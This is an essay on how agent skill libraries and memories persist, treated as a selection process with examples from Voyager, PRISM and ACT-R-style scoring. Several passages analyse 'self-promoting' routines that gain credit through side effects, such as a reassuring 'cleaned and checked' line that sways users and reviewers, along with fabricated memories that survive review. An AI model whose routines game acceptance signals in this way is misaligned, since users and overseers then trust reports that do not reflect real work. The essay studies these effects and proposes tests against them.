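# Skill libraries and agent memory as a selection process: which stored routines persist, and why

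## How agents store and reuse what worked

A skill library stores procedures outside an AI model so that an agent can look them up and reuse them. After solving a task, the agent saves what it did (as a program, a set of instructions or a record of the steps) and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. Many libraries also have rules for scoring, rewriting and deleting items, so some stay in use for a long time while others disappear. Researchers call these items skills, workflows, memories or cases. Below, "routine" means any of these items, and "library" means the whole store.

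These agents run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that uses one or more such models to carry out complex tasks through interaction, reasoning and decision making, often with tools or a memory. In practice, ordinary software around the model (the "harness") runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text, repeating this until the task is done.

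A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed during use. The model can still learn within a task because the record so far sits in its context window, the text it can read at one time, but the next task starts with a fresh window. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has debugged the same kind of error a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new.

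Some systems retrain the model on its own experience instead of storing routines in a library. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of retraining: it takes a lot of computation, it can damage abilities the model already had, and there is no reliable way to roll back a mistake. A library file takes little computation to write and is easy to delete.

Zhou and colleagues have a formula that makes it clear how a frozen model can learn at all. Let *M* be the library, *s* the current situation, *c* a stored case and *a* an action. Then the agent's behaviour π is

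π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over every case c in M.

Here p is the language model, which never changes, and μ is the chance that retrieval picks a particular case. The agent's behaviour is an average of what the model would do with each case, weighted by that case's chance of being retrieved. Adding a case to *M* or changing μ changes how the agent acts, so everything it learns in this way is in the contents of the library and the rule for choosing from it.

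### Voyager

The usual starting point is *Voyager* (2023), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues connected GPT-4 to the game Minecraft and let it propose its own tasks, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. The appendix includes several of the routines that the agent saved, such as `craftWoodenPlanks`, which turns a log into planks.

GPT-4 first writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains some basic commands (mine a block, craft an item), a few routines from the library, and the warning that "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." Voyager runs the function in the game and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which tries again. In one published example, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after seeing the error. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to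 another task.

Voyager uses a separate call to GPT-4 as a critic. The critic receives the task and the agent's state afterwards (inventory, health, position and so on), but not the program, and judges whether the agent succeeded. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of evolving libraries, lists this check as a unit test, but it is looser than one because it relies on a model's judgment.

If the critic approves, the cheaper model GPT-3.5 describes the function in at most six sentences, and Voyager files the program under an *embedding* of that description. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right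 angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose for illustration that "craft planks" is (0.9, 0.1), "turn logs into boards" is (0.8, 0.2) and "fight a zombie" is (0.1, 0.9). The cosine between the two woodworking phrases is about 0.99, although they share no words, and the cosine between "craft planks" and "fight a zombie" is about 0.22.

When a new task comes up, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager embeds that suggestion together with feedback from the game, then adds the five routines with the closest descriptions to GPT-4's prompt. Because the comparison is between texts, two routines can have close descriptions even though their programs behave differently. *SkillZip* (2026) raises this problem for executable skills in general, noting that similar wording can hide a missing precondition or safety check.

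GPT-4 can then call the retrieved routines inside new ones. `craftWoodenPlanks` looks for a log in the inventory and calls `mineWoodLog` if there is none. `mineWoodLog` is not one of the supplied commands, so it presumably came from an earlier task. The printed routine for smelting iron also calls `craftFurnace`, and the one for fishing calls `craftFishingRod`. A routine can therefore stay in use because other routines call it, even if the agent would not retrieve it for its own sake.

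Wang and colleagues ran Voyager with and without its skill library, three times each. The library made little difference for early goals. Stone tools took 11 rounds of prompting with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, and only the version with the library ever made a diamond tool, in one run of three. The gap was wider when the agent was put into a new world with unfamiliar tasks, where a compass took 18 rounds instead of 26. AutoGPT, a different agent, had failed all four of these tasks, but completed three of them at least once when given the finished library. Three runs per condition is a small sample, and because the comparison adds or removes the whole library, it doesn't measure how much a single routine such as `craftWoodenPlanks` contributed.

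Research on such libraries has grown quickly since 2024. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which runs through the end of May 2026, 2 are from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Odyssey, a Minecraft system, has a library of 223 routines, some of them carried over from Voyager, so code that one agent wrote became available to another. The idea has also spread to robots. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes RAX, a system that tests each routine on the physical robot before storing it and that reused four stored routines in a six-stage tidying task.

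Companies have also adopted the idea. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format for storing skills as folders of instructions and scripts, which the company made an open standard that December. By November 2026, Griffiths's *Build once, run on any agent* (2026) had explained to GitHub's users how to share such files between agents, and *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, had described a commercial service that learns skills from records of agents' runs.

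### Code, procedures and cases

Voyager's routines are executable code, and the same approach works outside games. The web agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) turns successful sequences of clicks and keystrokes into small programs, verifies them and calls them on later tasks. Its success rate on general web tasks rose by 23.5%. Storing routines as code lets an agent test them by running them, though a successful run shows only that the routine worked under those conditions.

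A written procedure is text that the model reads before it acts. In Anthropic's format, the main file is called SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, the model at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, so retrieval can work from a list instead of embeddings. People write many of these files, but agents can write them too. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent revises a natural-language skill using feedback from program repairs, then stores it and retrieves it for later repairs, while the model stays frozen. Text is more flexible than code but harder to test, because its effect depends on how the model interprets it. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a loaded skill can influence an agent's planning, edits, tests and decision to stop.

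The remaining option is to store the past case largely unprocessed and show it to the model as an example. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) saved complete records of only the tasks an agent solved, and retrieved the most similar records at every decision. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the success rate rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger gain than they got by switching to a stronger model. But some of the saved records caused failures when the agent retrieved them. The agent had originally succeeded despite a bad step, and it repeated that step when it followed the example.

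Many systems mix these forms. *LifeMem* (2026), for instance, retrieves both similar past cases from the same environment and general skills drawn from several environments. The form affects which routines persist mainly because it limits the evidence an agent can collect about a routine's worth.

### The cycle

Whatever its form, a routine passes through a series of decisions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three operations, Jiang and colleagues into seven stages, and Li into eight. The six steps below are the points where a rule, or the model itself, can favour one routine over another.

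| Step | Decision | What Voyager does |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Does a new routine enter the library? | Yes, if the critic reports success |
| Retrieve | Which few routines go before the model for this task? | The five with the closest descriptions |
| Use | Does the model follow, adapt or ignore them? | GPT-4 decides as it writes the next program |
| Credit | How does the result change a routine's score? | There is no score |
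| Refine | Should the agent rewrite, merge or generalise the routine? | It revises before storing, for up to four rounds |
| Prune | Which routines leave active use? | None: the library only grows |

Voyager has detailed rules for the first half of the table and almost none for the second. Later systems have rules for more of the table, but they differ in how strict they are, even at the first step. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one robot system, ASPIRE, that accepts a repair only after a fresh agent has reproduced its success, and another that packages successful runs without a separate check.

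To see how the steps interact, imagine an office agent that cleans about a hundred spreadsheets a month. Its library holds three routines.

- `fix-dates` is a code function that converts a column of dates to a single format. About sixty files a month need it.
- `tidy-sheet` is a written procedure with the description "clean up a messy spreadsheet". It removes stray spaces, evens out the fonts and adds a line at the top of the file that reads "cleaned and checked". It makes a real difference to perhaps five files a month.
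- `repair-totals` is a saved case in which the agent rebuilt the broken sum formulas in a quarterly report. Two or three files a quarter need it, and without it the agent gets them wrong.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the March sales file, and the prompt has room for two routines. Retrieval picks `fix-dates` and `tidy-sheet`, whose description nearly repeats the request. The model applies both, and the user accepts the file. If the scoring rule gives a point to every routine in the prompt, both gain a point, even though only the dates were wrong. `repair-totals`, which wasn't needed because the totals were correct, gains nothing.

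*SkillForge* (2026) points out that when a library learns from results, it is hard to tell whether a skill caused a success or merely coincided with it unless there is a record of which skills the agent actually used. Ideally, a library would measure a routine's *causal contribution*, which is the difference between the agent's success with the routine and its success on the same tasks without it. This requires repeating the tasks with the routine removed, which takes a lot of computation, so most rules rely on measures that need less.

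Agents use those scores, where they exist, to refine and prune their skills. An agent might merge `tidy-sheet` with `fix-dates` because they often appear together, or delete `repair-totals` after two idle months, just before the end of the quarter, when it might be needed again. Leaving the library alone can also cause problems. Zhou and colleagues observe that most systems keep adding cases without curating them, until the burden of searching outweighs the benefit. Soatto (2026) found in *When Agent Skills Go Stale* that once-helpful skills can hurt performance after the environment changes. Rewriting can also make skills less useful, as it did in the experiments in Chen's *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), where models revised skills without any feedback.

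Li calls verification "the selection pressure that decides which generated artifacts become library state". Whether the comparison with natural selection holds depends on conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin (roughly, variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction). In Voyager, the critic infers success from indirect signs. Its instructions include worked examples in which rotten flesh in the inventory is taken to mean that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar that it ate. These signs are reasonable, and the critic is clearly useful, since Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without it. But a program that did nothing would pass the eating test if the agent was not hungry to begin with.

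As printed, `craftWoodenPlanks` has a fault. When the inventory holds no log, the function mines one but never checks the inventory again, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. Most likely the agent already had a log when the critic checked its work. The fault is also easy to miss afterwards, because the failed call leaves a log in the inventory and the next attempt succeeds. The library stored the working and broken parts together under one description. A rule meant to keep useful routines can rely only on signs of usefulness, such as a critic's verdict, a similarity score or a count of past successes, so it can also keep faulty code.

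## When keeping some routines and dropping others counts as selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced evolution by natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, which biologists call differences in fitness. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do too. The population will change as long as all three principles hold.

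Lewontin's principles don't depend on genes. He pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents because of culture as well as chromosomes, and he applied the principles to molecules, cells and whole populations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) extends them beyond biology, replacing heredity with the looser idea of "retention" and counting legal systems, languages and car designs among the things that evolve. By that standard, a library of routines might evolve too.

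### Testing a library against Lewontin's conditions

Stored routines vary. In the office agent's library, `tidy-sheet` has a broad description and `fix-dates` a narrow one, and the routines also differ in length, form and how often they work. This variation isn't random, because a model writes each routine to solve a particular task. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) accepts directed variation but adds that natural selection may then explain less. This matters a lot for a library, because when a stored routine works well, the model that wrote it and the check that admitted it may explain most of its success, leaving little to be explained by what happened in the library afterwards.

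Whether routines differ in fitness depends on the library's rules. Voyager never deletes routines, so they all survive, but the agent retrieves some more often than others and builds more new functions on them, which is a little like a difference in fertility. In a library with pruning rules, routines also differ in survival. They usually compete too, since only a few fit in the prompt, but Lewontin's conditions don't require competition. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

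Simply keeping or deleting routines is hard to reconcile with the requirement of heritability, because a file that sits unchanged has no parents or offspring whose traits could be correlated. Lewontin considered a similar case in the origin of life. If the first complex molecules formed by chance, without serving as templates for more of their kind, there was "no reproduction or heredity and so no possibility of natural selection". Revising or merging routines comes closer to heredity, because the new version resembles the old one.

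Godfrey-Smith describes an example that matches a pruned library almost exactly. In a population of types A and B, nobody reproduces for a time, but B individuals die faster because they resist disease less well, so A's share rises. He calls this culling and treats it as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient alone. His summary of the full process requires variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction. By that standard, an agent that deletes its forty worst routines has only culled its library. He also warns against drawing the boundary too sharply, because when generations overlap there is no natural point at which culling ends and the next generation begins.

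### Selection without reproduction

Several philosophers and biologists think the emphasis on reproduction is a mistake. Frédéric Bouchard uses the example of the quaking aspen, which often spreads by sending up new trunks from a shared root system. What looks like a forest can be a single tree, and people believe the largest covers more than 100 acres. Bouchard argues that such a tree can succeed in evolution by lasting and growing, without reproducing. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, objects that each new trunk is in effect the offspring of an older one, so reproduction still happens at a smaller scale.

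Ford Doolittle has defended two ideas that fit libraries better. The first is selection by survival, in which the durable members of a shrinking population make up a growing share of it, even though none of them reproduce or compete. The second, which he developed with colleagues under the slogan "It's the song, not the singer", is that a pattern can persist while the things that carry it out are replaced. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the example of the nitrogen cycle, which has lasted about 2.7 billion years although the species involved have changed a great deal. A library can also contain such patterns. For example, an instruction to check the inventory before crafting could survive several complete rewrites of the file it first appeared in.

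Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses the word "survivors" for things that persist or perish but never reproduce. His example, taken from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, is granite. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains remain, which is why most beaches are the remains of eroded granite. Bourrat calls this weak natural selection and argues that it is the same process as full biological natural selection, though it can rarely build anything complex. He simulated 5,000 survivors with randomly chosen chances of living through each round, and they soon died out. When he let one of them produce new individuals that did not inherit that ability, the population lasted longer but still died out.

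Routines in a skill library don't reproduce, but the library doesn't run out of new ones because the agent keeps writing them. *Populations without Reproduction* (Charbonneau, 2014) argues that evolution requires two things that reproduction provides, a supply of new members (generation) and a way to carry the effects of past selection forward (memory), and that having parents and offspring is only one way to get them. In its thought experiment, a machine makes a batch of bacteria, exposes them to some pressure, records which did well, and uses those records to make the next batch. The population adapts even though no bacterium has a parent. An agent that writes new routines with its past successes in the prompt works much like this machine.

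Papale uses these ideas to define two grades of natural selection. Minimal natural selection requires memory, meaning that the population's make-up correlates with its earlier make-up, and variation that affects fitness. Paradigmatic natural selection, the kind that produces adaptations, also requires the population to regenerate its numbers by some means. Almost any library that prunes routines and keeps admitting new ones seems to meet all these conditions, so the definition may be too easy to satisfy. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection*, reply that none of Charbonneau's or Papale's empirical cases shows paradigmatic natural selection without lineages of parents and offspring.

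Arthur tries to avoid the dispute by leaving natural selection as it is and defining a wider category, cumulative selection, that doesn't require a population. A system undergoes it if its features vary, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state is similar in persistence to the recent ones. Arthur's example is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Spinning all the wheels once a second until they spell a given phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If every correct letter stays fixed once it appears, the expected time falls to about ten minutes. If correct letters change back too often, the search becomes no better than random guessing, and an agent that rewrites its good routines too freely would have the same problem.

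Arthur's category excludes sieves. Pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes sorts it by size but adds no new gravel, so nothing can accumulate. Arthur excludes the simplest form of Doolittle's selection by survival for the same reason. An ecosystem that keeps receiving new species qualifies, and a library that keeps receiving new routines looks similar if we treat the whole library as the system.

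A simulation in *How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) shows how persistence could also influence what gets made. It starts with the letters A, B and C. In each round, the program joins 100 randomly chosen pairs of strings and adds five fresh letters. Most strings vanish after one round, but a few last for 30, 50 or 100 rounds. The long-lived strings accumulate, so the program picks them more often as material for new ones, and they come to dominate even though no string copies itself. The entropy of the population, a measure of how evenly it is spread over different strings, fell from about 6 bits to about 4.

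Something similar could happen in Voyager, where a routine that stays in the library has more chances to become part of a new one. The comparison is loose because Adler's program picks strings in proportion to how many copies exist, while Voyager keeps one copy of each routine and picks by similarity. Adler also assigned the lifetimes by hand, so the simulation shows the effects of unequal persistence but not its cause. Adler (2026) notes in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* that the result demonstrates selection but does not by itself demonstrate open-ended evolution.

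Applied to libraries, the definitions give different answers mainly in the middle rows of this table.

| What happens in the library | Godfrey-Smith | Papale | Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prunes and adds nothing | Culling only | Minimal selection | A sieve, so no |
| The agent prunes and adds unrelated new routines | Culling only | Arguably paradigmatic | Yes, for the library as a whole |
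| The agent writes new routines using the ones it kept | Depends on whether a kept routine counts as a parent | Paradigmatic | Yes |
| The agent copies kept routines with small changes | Natural selection | Paradigmatic | Yes |

Much of this disagreement is about words, as Bourrat says of his own part in it. Everyone in the dispute accepts that differences between things can make some last longer than others, and that this changes what a collection contains. This is differential persistence, and any library with a pruning rule can have it. Reproduction, or some substitute for it, adds the ability to build on earlier success.

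### The Price equation

The Price equation separates change that comes from some items doing better than others from change that comes from the items themselves altering. In the form Godfrey-Smith uses, it is

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ).

Z is the value of some trait for one individual, and ΔZ̄ is the change in the population's average. w is relative fitness, an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. Cov(w, Z) is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The last term is the average difference in the trait between individuals and their descendants, weighted by fitness.

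Take a library of ten routines, five with broad descriptions (Z = 1) and five with narrow ones (Z = 0). The average is 0.50. The agent prunes the library, and four broad routines and two narrow ones survive. Treat survival as fitness, so that a survivor scores 1 and a deleted routine 0. The average fitness is 0.6, which gives each survivor a relative fitness of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The covariance is the average of w × Z minus the product of the two averages:

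Cov(w, Z) = (4 × 1.67)/10 − 1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.17.

The surviving routines have not changed, so the second term is zero. The share of broad routines rises by 0.17, from 0.50 to 0.67, which matches the direct count of four out of six. Deletion produced all of this change, since no routines were copied.

If the agent now rewrites one of the two surviving narrow routines and gives it a broad description, that routine's Z goes from 0 to 1, and the second term becomes (1.67 × 1)/10, or about 0.17. Five of the six routines are now broad, a share of 0.83, and pruning and editing each account for half of the rise since the start. If the agent had instead narrowed the description of one of the four broad routines, the second term would have been −0.17 and the share would have gone back to 0.50. Comparing the library before and after would then show no trend, although pruning had strongly favoured broad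 descriptions. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological version of this, due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a bias in inheritance exactly cancels the effect of selection.

The two terms are hard to separate because agents probably edit the routines they use most, and part of the change then depends on survival and editing together. Godfrey-Smith shows that one can put this part into either term, and sees no principled reason to prefer one choice. Anyone claiming that "60% of the change was selection" would therefore need to state which version of the equation they used.

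The equation also doesn't explain why the broad routines survived. If the agent had picked its six survivors at random, it would still have kept at least four of the five broad ones about 26% of the time (55 of the 210 possible sets). A positive covariance in a library this small is therefore weak evidence that descriptions affected which routines survived.

### Selection of a routine and selection for a property

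The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses deer to illustrate a closely related point. When swift deer survive better, the individual deer is the thing selected, and swiftness is the property selected for. If the swift deer also happen to have darker coats, dark coats will become more common too. This is selection of dark-coated deer but not selection for dark coats, because the colour didn't help them survive.

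In Godfrey-Smith's account too, a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. To find out what selection favoured, one therefore has to know what caused the survival. He considers a more statistical approach, which compares how well individuals did with how well one would expect them to do, but rejects it because an outcome can match the expectation by accident.

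A self-perpetuating routine is one whose own effects make the agent more likely to keep, retrieve or copy it than its causal contribution to the task warrants. In Sober's terms, there is selection of the routine for some effect other than helping with the task. The definition doesn't require the routine to have a wish to survive or the model that wrote it to have a plan. For example, the model may have made `tidy-sheet` write "cleaned and checked" at the top of a file as an ordinary way to keep files neat. If the line makes users accept files more readily, and acceptance earns credit, the line still helps to keep `tidy-sheet` in the library.

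One could test this with two versions of `tidy-sheet` that clean spreadsheets equally well and differ only in whether they include the line. If the version with the line earns more credit and stays longer, the line caused the difference. The comparison also offers a way to measure how much persistence a routine's real usefulness warrants.

Biology offers close parallels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of normal ones. In a mutant of another mould, *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles also spread within the cell, but a mould that contains only these particles dies, which limits their spread. Selection among whole organisms therefore opposes selection among the particles inside them. A single agent has no rivals to be selected against, so any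 check on its library has to come from the rules for scoring and pruning, or from a person who inspects it.

A routine with a good record may therefore owe it to any of four causes.

The simplest is that the routine is useful, as `fix-dates` is.

A routine can also build a good record by luck. For example, an agent might try a routine that removes duplicate rows on four files that have none. If the user accepts all four files, the routine has a perfect record even though it has never removed a row. This is Godfrey-Smith's case of accident, in which individuals with some trait happen to leave more offspring although the trait made no difference.

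Other routines, called hitchhikers, gain credit because the agent retrieves them together with something useful, as it did with `tidy-sheet` on the March sales file. Biologists call a similar effect a correlated response, where a trait spreads because it tends to occur with another trait that selection favours.

Self-promoting routines change something that the scoring, retrieval or pruning rule responds to, as `tidy-sheet` does with its reassuring line. A routine can persist for several different reasons. `tidy-sheet` is useful on a few files, a hitchhiker on many more and possibly self-promoting on all of them.

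These advantages also last for different lengths of time. An advantage due to luck fades as the agent handles more files. A hitchhiker keeps its advantage as long as its companion stays useful and the two appear together. A self-promoting routine keeps its advantage until someone changes the rule it happens to satisfy.

The test for causal contribution is to remove a routine and repeat the same tasks. It identifies useful routines only if their side effects don't influence the measure of success. Suppose the measure is whether the user accepts the file. Removing `tidy-sheet` also removes its reassuring line, so users check more carefully and send more files back. The routine then appears useful even if it didn't improve the files. The test needs a measure that the line can't influence, such as a comparison of each cell with a known correct answer.

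### Natural and artificial selection

A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk chooses the trait being selected. Skill libraries are similar, since designers write the rules for which routines to keep. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) develop this comparison for agents that share a memory. They call the process that determines which memories persist a "selection regime" and distinguish four types.

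Under ungoverned persistence, the system stores whatever the agents write, which favours memories that are easy to produce and lets false ones stay. Under automatic selection, tests or metrics determine what is kept. This works for anything measurable, but a measure can stop tracking what it stood for once a system optimises it (a Goodhart effect). In a constitutional or hybrid regime, people write principles and software enforces them, so the regime misses whatever the principles leave out. Cuadros and colleagues reserve the name "human-ratified artificial selection" for the last regime, in which a person or committee approves each memory. It can favour good judgment, which is hard to measure cleanly, but it creates a bottleneck and is subject to the reviewer's biases.

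By this scheme Voyager mixes two regimes. Its critic selects automatically at the entrance, and from then on persistence is ungoverned.

The evidence comes from a single running system. Before the system had a review process, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. By late April 2026 it had 12 records of events, ten of them approved by the operator, and a register of versions that kept a failed candidate alongside the revision that replaced it. A fabricated memory still appeared after the review process was in place, and it led to a new rule about when agents should abstain. Cuadros and colleagues say that these records illustrate their design but do not show that it works better than the alternatives.

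They also call a memory "heritable" if it is durable enough to reload, influential enough to shape behaviour and portable enough to reach later agents or sessions. These criteria are useful, but they describe persistence. Lewontin's third condition is that offspring resemble their parents, and a memory that later sessions only reload has no offspring.

Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the division between natural and artificial selection, and he seems to be right about libraries. Human reviewers can select only for what they can see. If they approve routines by skimming the output, the reassuring line "cleaned and checked" can persuade them to keep a routine, just as it raises the routine's score under a scoring rule. Human review helps to the extent that reviewers look at something closer to causal contribution, for example by rerunning the task without the routine.

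### PRISM's equation for confidence

Mishra (2026), in *PRISM*, took the comparison with evolution furthest and wrote an equation for it. PRISM is a memory system that several agents can share. Each memory has a confidence score κ, and a fitness f, which is the share of its recent retrievals that led to a response with a positive evaluation:

f = successful retrievals / (total retrievals + ε).

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Confidence then changes according to

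dκᵢ/dt = κᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) − λκᵢ + μ.

The first part comes from the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread in a population. Memories with above-average fitness gain confidence, and the others lose it. The second part makes all confidence decay at a rate λ. The third adds a constant μ to every memory's confidence. Mishra calls this "mutation", but it only stops old variants from fading completely and doesn't create new ones. The full equation changes confidence scores but doesn't copy memories. New variants come from a separate part of PRISM that extracts memories from conversations.

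Mishra states a theorem that the store converges to an "Evolutionary Stable Memory Set", a collection whose average fitness no newcomer could raise. The proof does not hold. According to its last step, every memory with confidence above μ/λ ends up with exactly average fitness. Setting the equation to zero gives a different answer:

κᵢ = μ / (λ + f̄ − fᵢ).

A memory of average fitness has a confidence of μ/λ, so any memory above that level is better than average. The proof then covers only newcomers that are no better than average, which could not have raised the average anyway, so it does not establish the theorem. The theorem is also false, because a newcomer that succeeds 90% of the time would improve a store whose memories all succeed 50% of the time.

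The proof also has smaller errors. It relies on a quantity V that is supposed to fall until the system comes to rest, but the decay term in V's rate of change has the wrong sign (it should be −λV), and the derivation ignores that the average f̄ changes with confidence. The printed formula for f̄ also contains a stray division by the number of memories. In a store of 185 memories, the formula as printed would make the average so small that nearly every memory counted as far above it, and confidence would grow without limit.

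With that misprint corrected, the equation converges if each memory's success rate stays fixed, even though its proof is flawed. Total confidence in a store of n memories settles at nμ/λ, and each memory's share of it approaches a single stable value from any starting point. This is because the shares follow a replicator equation with uniform mutation, which has only one stable state. The result doesn't cover newly added memories, and in practice success rates shift with the tasks that arrive and the other memories the agent retrieves.

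In the stable state, moderate differences in success rate also produce large differences in confidence. Suppose a store using PRISM's best-performing settings, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.005, holds just two memories, one successful in 80% of its retrievals and the other in 50%. Their confidence settles at about 0.98 and 0.016. The second memory's confidence ends up this low even if it handles harder tasks for which the store has nothing better.

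Replicator dynamics may still be a good engineering choice. When Mishra removed them, PRISM's score on questions about long conversations fell from 88.1 to 85.2, and its rate of improvement on a route-planning problem fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The figures come with no spread across runs, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference is noise.

PRISM selects memories by their fitness, f, which depends on the other memories retrieved with them as well as on their own contribution. In the office agent's library, `tidy-sheet` and `fix-dates` would end with the same confidence if the agent always retrieved them together, and `repair-totals` would have a fitness of zero if the agent never used it.

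## How being retrieved leads to being retrieved again

A library that adds past use to its retrieval score creates a loop. The agent uses a routine, the routine's score rises, and the agent becomes more likely to pick it next time. This often helps, because agents tend to need the same routines again. But the loop can also keep a routine in use just because it succeeded a few times early on.

### What goes into a retrieval score

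Many scores for ranking memories build on Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which a language model plays a group of characters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the simulation ranks memories by recency, relevance and importance. Two memories that tie on all three get the same priority, even if one records criticism and the other praise. The model rates a memory's importance when storing it, and Simsek (2026) points out in *When to Forget* that the rating never changes afterwards. Retrieving a memory can raise its recency score, but only if recency is measured from the last retrieval.

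Other systems count uses directly. A formula in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) has most of the usual ingredients. Its main terms are

A = η·s + ln(n + 1) − d·ln(Δt + 1) + βκ.

Here s is the similarity between the routine and the current task, n is the number of successful uses, Δt is the time since a successful use, and κ is salience, which works much like importance. The constants η, d and β set how much each part matters. The full version adds terms for associations, usefulness, verification and noise, and subtracts a penalty for problems such as staleness.

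| Term | Does using a routine raise it? |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the task | No |
| Importance or salience | Only if the system revises it after use |
| Number of successful uses | Yes |
| Recency | Yes, if it runs from the last use |
| Association with other memories | Yes, if use strengthens the links |
| Verification | Not by itself |

REALM, the system in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), reorganises the links around a memory each time the agent retrieves it, so it belongs in the association row.

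Suppose a user of the office agent writes that the totals in a report look wrong. `repair-totals` has a similarity of 0.9 to this request and `tidy-sheet` has 0.5. But `tidy-sheet` has 20 successful uses, the latest yesterday, while `repair-totals` has two, the latest 30 days ago. With d = 0.5 and equal salience, the terms for past use are 2.70 for `tidy-sheet` and −0.62 for `repair-totals`. `repair-totals`, the right routine here, ranks higher only if η is above about 8.3. If a designer sets η to 1, past use will nearly always outweigh relevance, even though that setting looks neutral.

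### The older model from psychology

The terms for past use come from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a computer model of human cognition. Its *base-level activation* measures how available a stored item is, given how often and how recently it has come up:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d).

Each t is the time since one past occurrence, and d, usually 0.5, sets the rate of forgetting. Every occurrence gives the base level a boost that fades quickly at first and slowly later. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) explains that ACT-R adds a term for the current context to this base level.

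The 2026 formula replaces the separate times of each use with a count of uses and one elapsed time, Δt. It is presented as an engineering approximation, but it can change which routine ranks higher. For example, under ACT-R, an old routine used 20 times a year ago and once yesterday scores 0.72, while a newer one used one, two and three days ago scores 0.83. If Δt runs from the latest use, the 2026 formula gives the old routine 2.74 and the newer one 1.04. A single recent use restores the full value of the 20 old ones, which makes it much harder for a new routine to displace one with a long history.

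Borrowing this model raises a more basic problem. ACT-R applies activation to facts and chooses between procedures by separately calculating their utility, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes. In a language-model agent, facts, procedures and past events are often the same kind of text entry with different tags, so a designer can easily apply the rule for facts to all of them. The agent then ranks a routine for cleaning spreadsheets by its familiarity rather than its utility.

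Activation is a sensible guide to what to keep ready when outside events determine what comes up. If people keep mentioning a colleague's name, the name is probably worth having ready. In a skill library, the agent's own retrieval produces many of the occurrences, so a routine's count partly reflects how high its count already was.

### Two equally good routines

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of such a loop. An urn holds one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers many variants, with applications in statistics, biology and economics.

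Let the two colours stand for routines A and B, which work equally well on the same tasks. Each starts with one ball and gains another whenever the agent retrieves it. The chance of any particular sequence with a retrievals of A and b of B is a!·b!/(a + b + 1)!. There are (a + b)!/(a!·b!) such sequences, so the chance of ending up with that split, in any order, is

1/(a + b + 1).

After 98 retrievals, every split between the two routines is equally likely, so 98 to 0 is as likely as 49 to 49. In the long run, each routine's share of retrievals settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*, 2014). So there is a one in five chance that one of the routines ends up with at least 90% of the retrievals, although neither is better.

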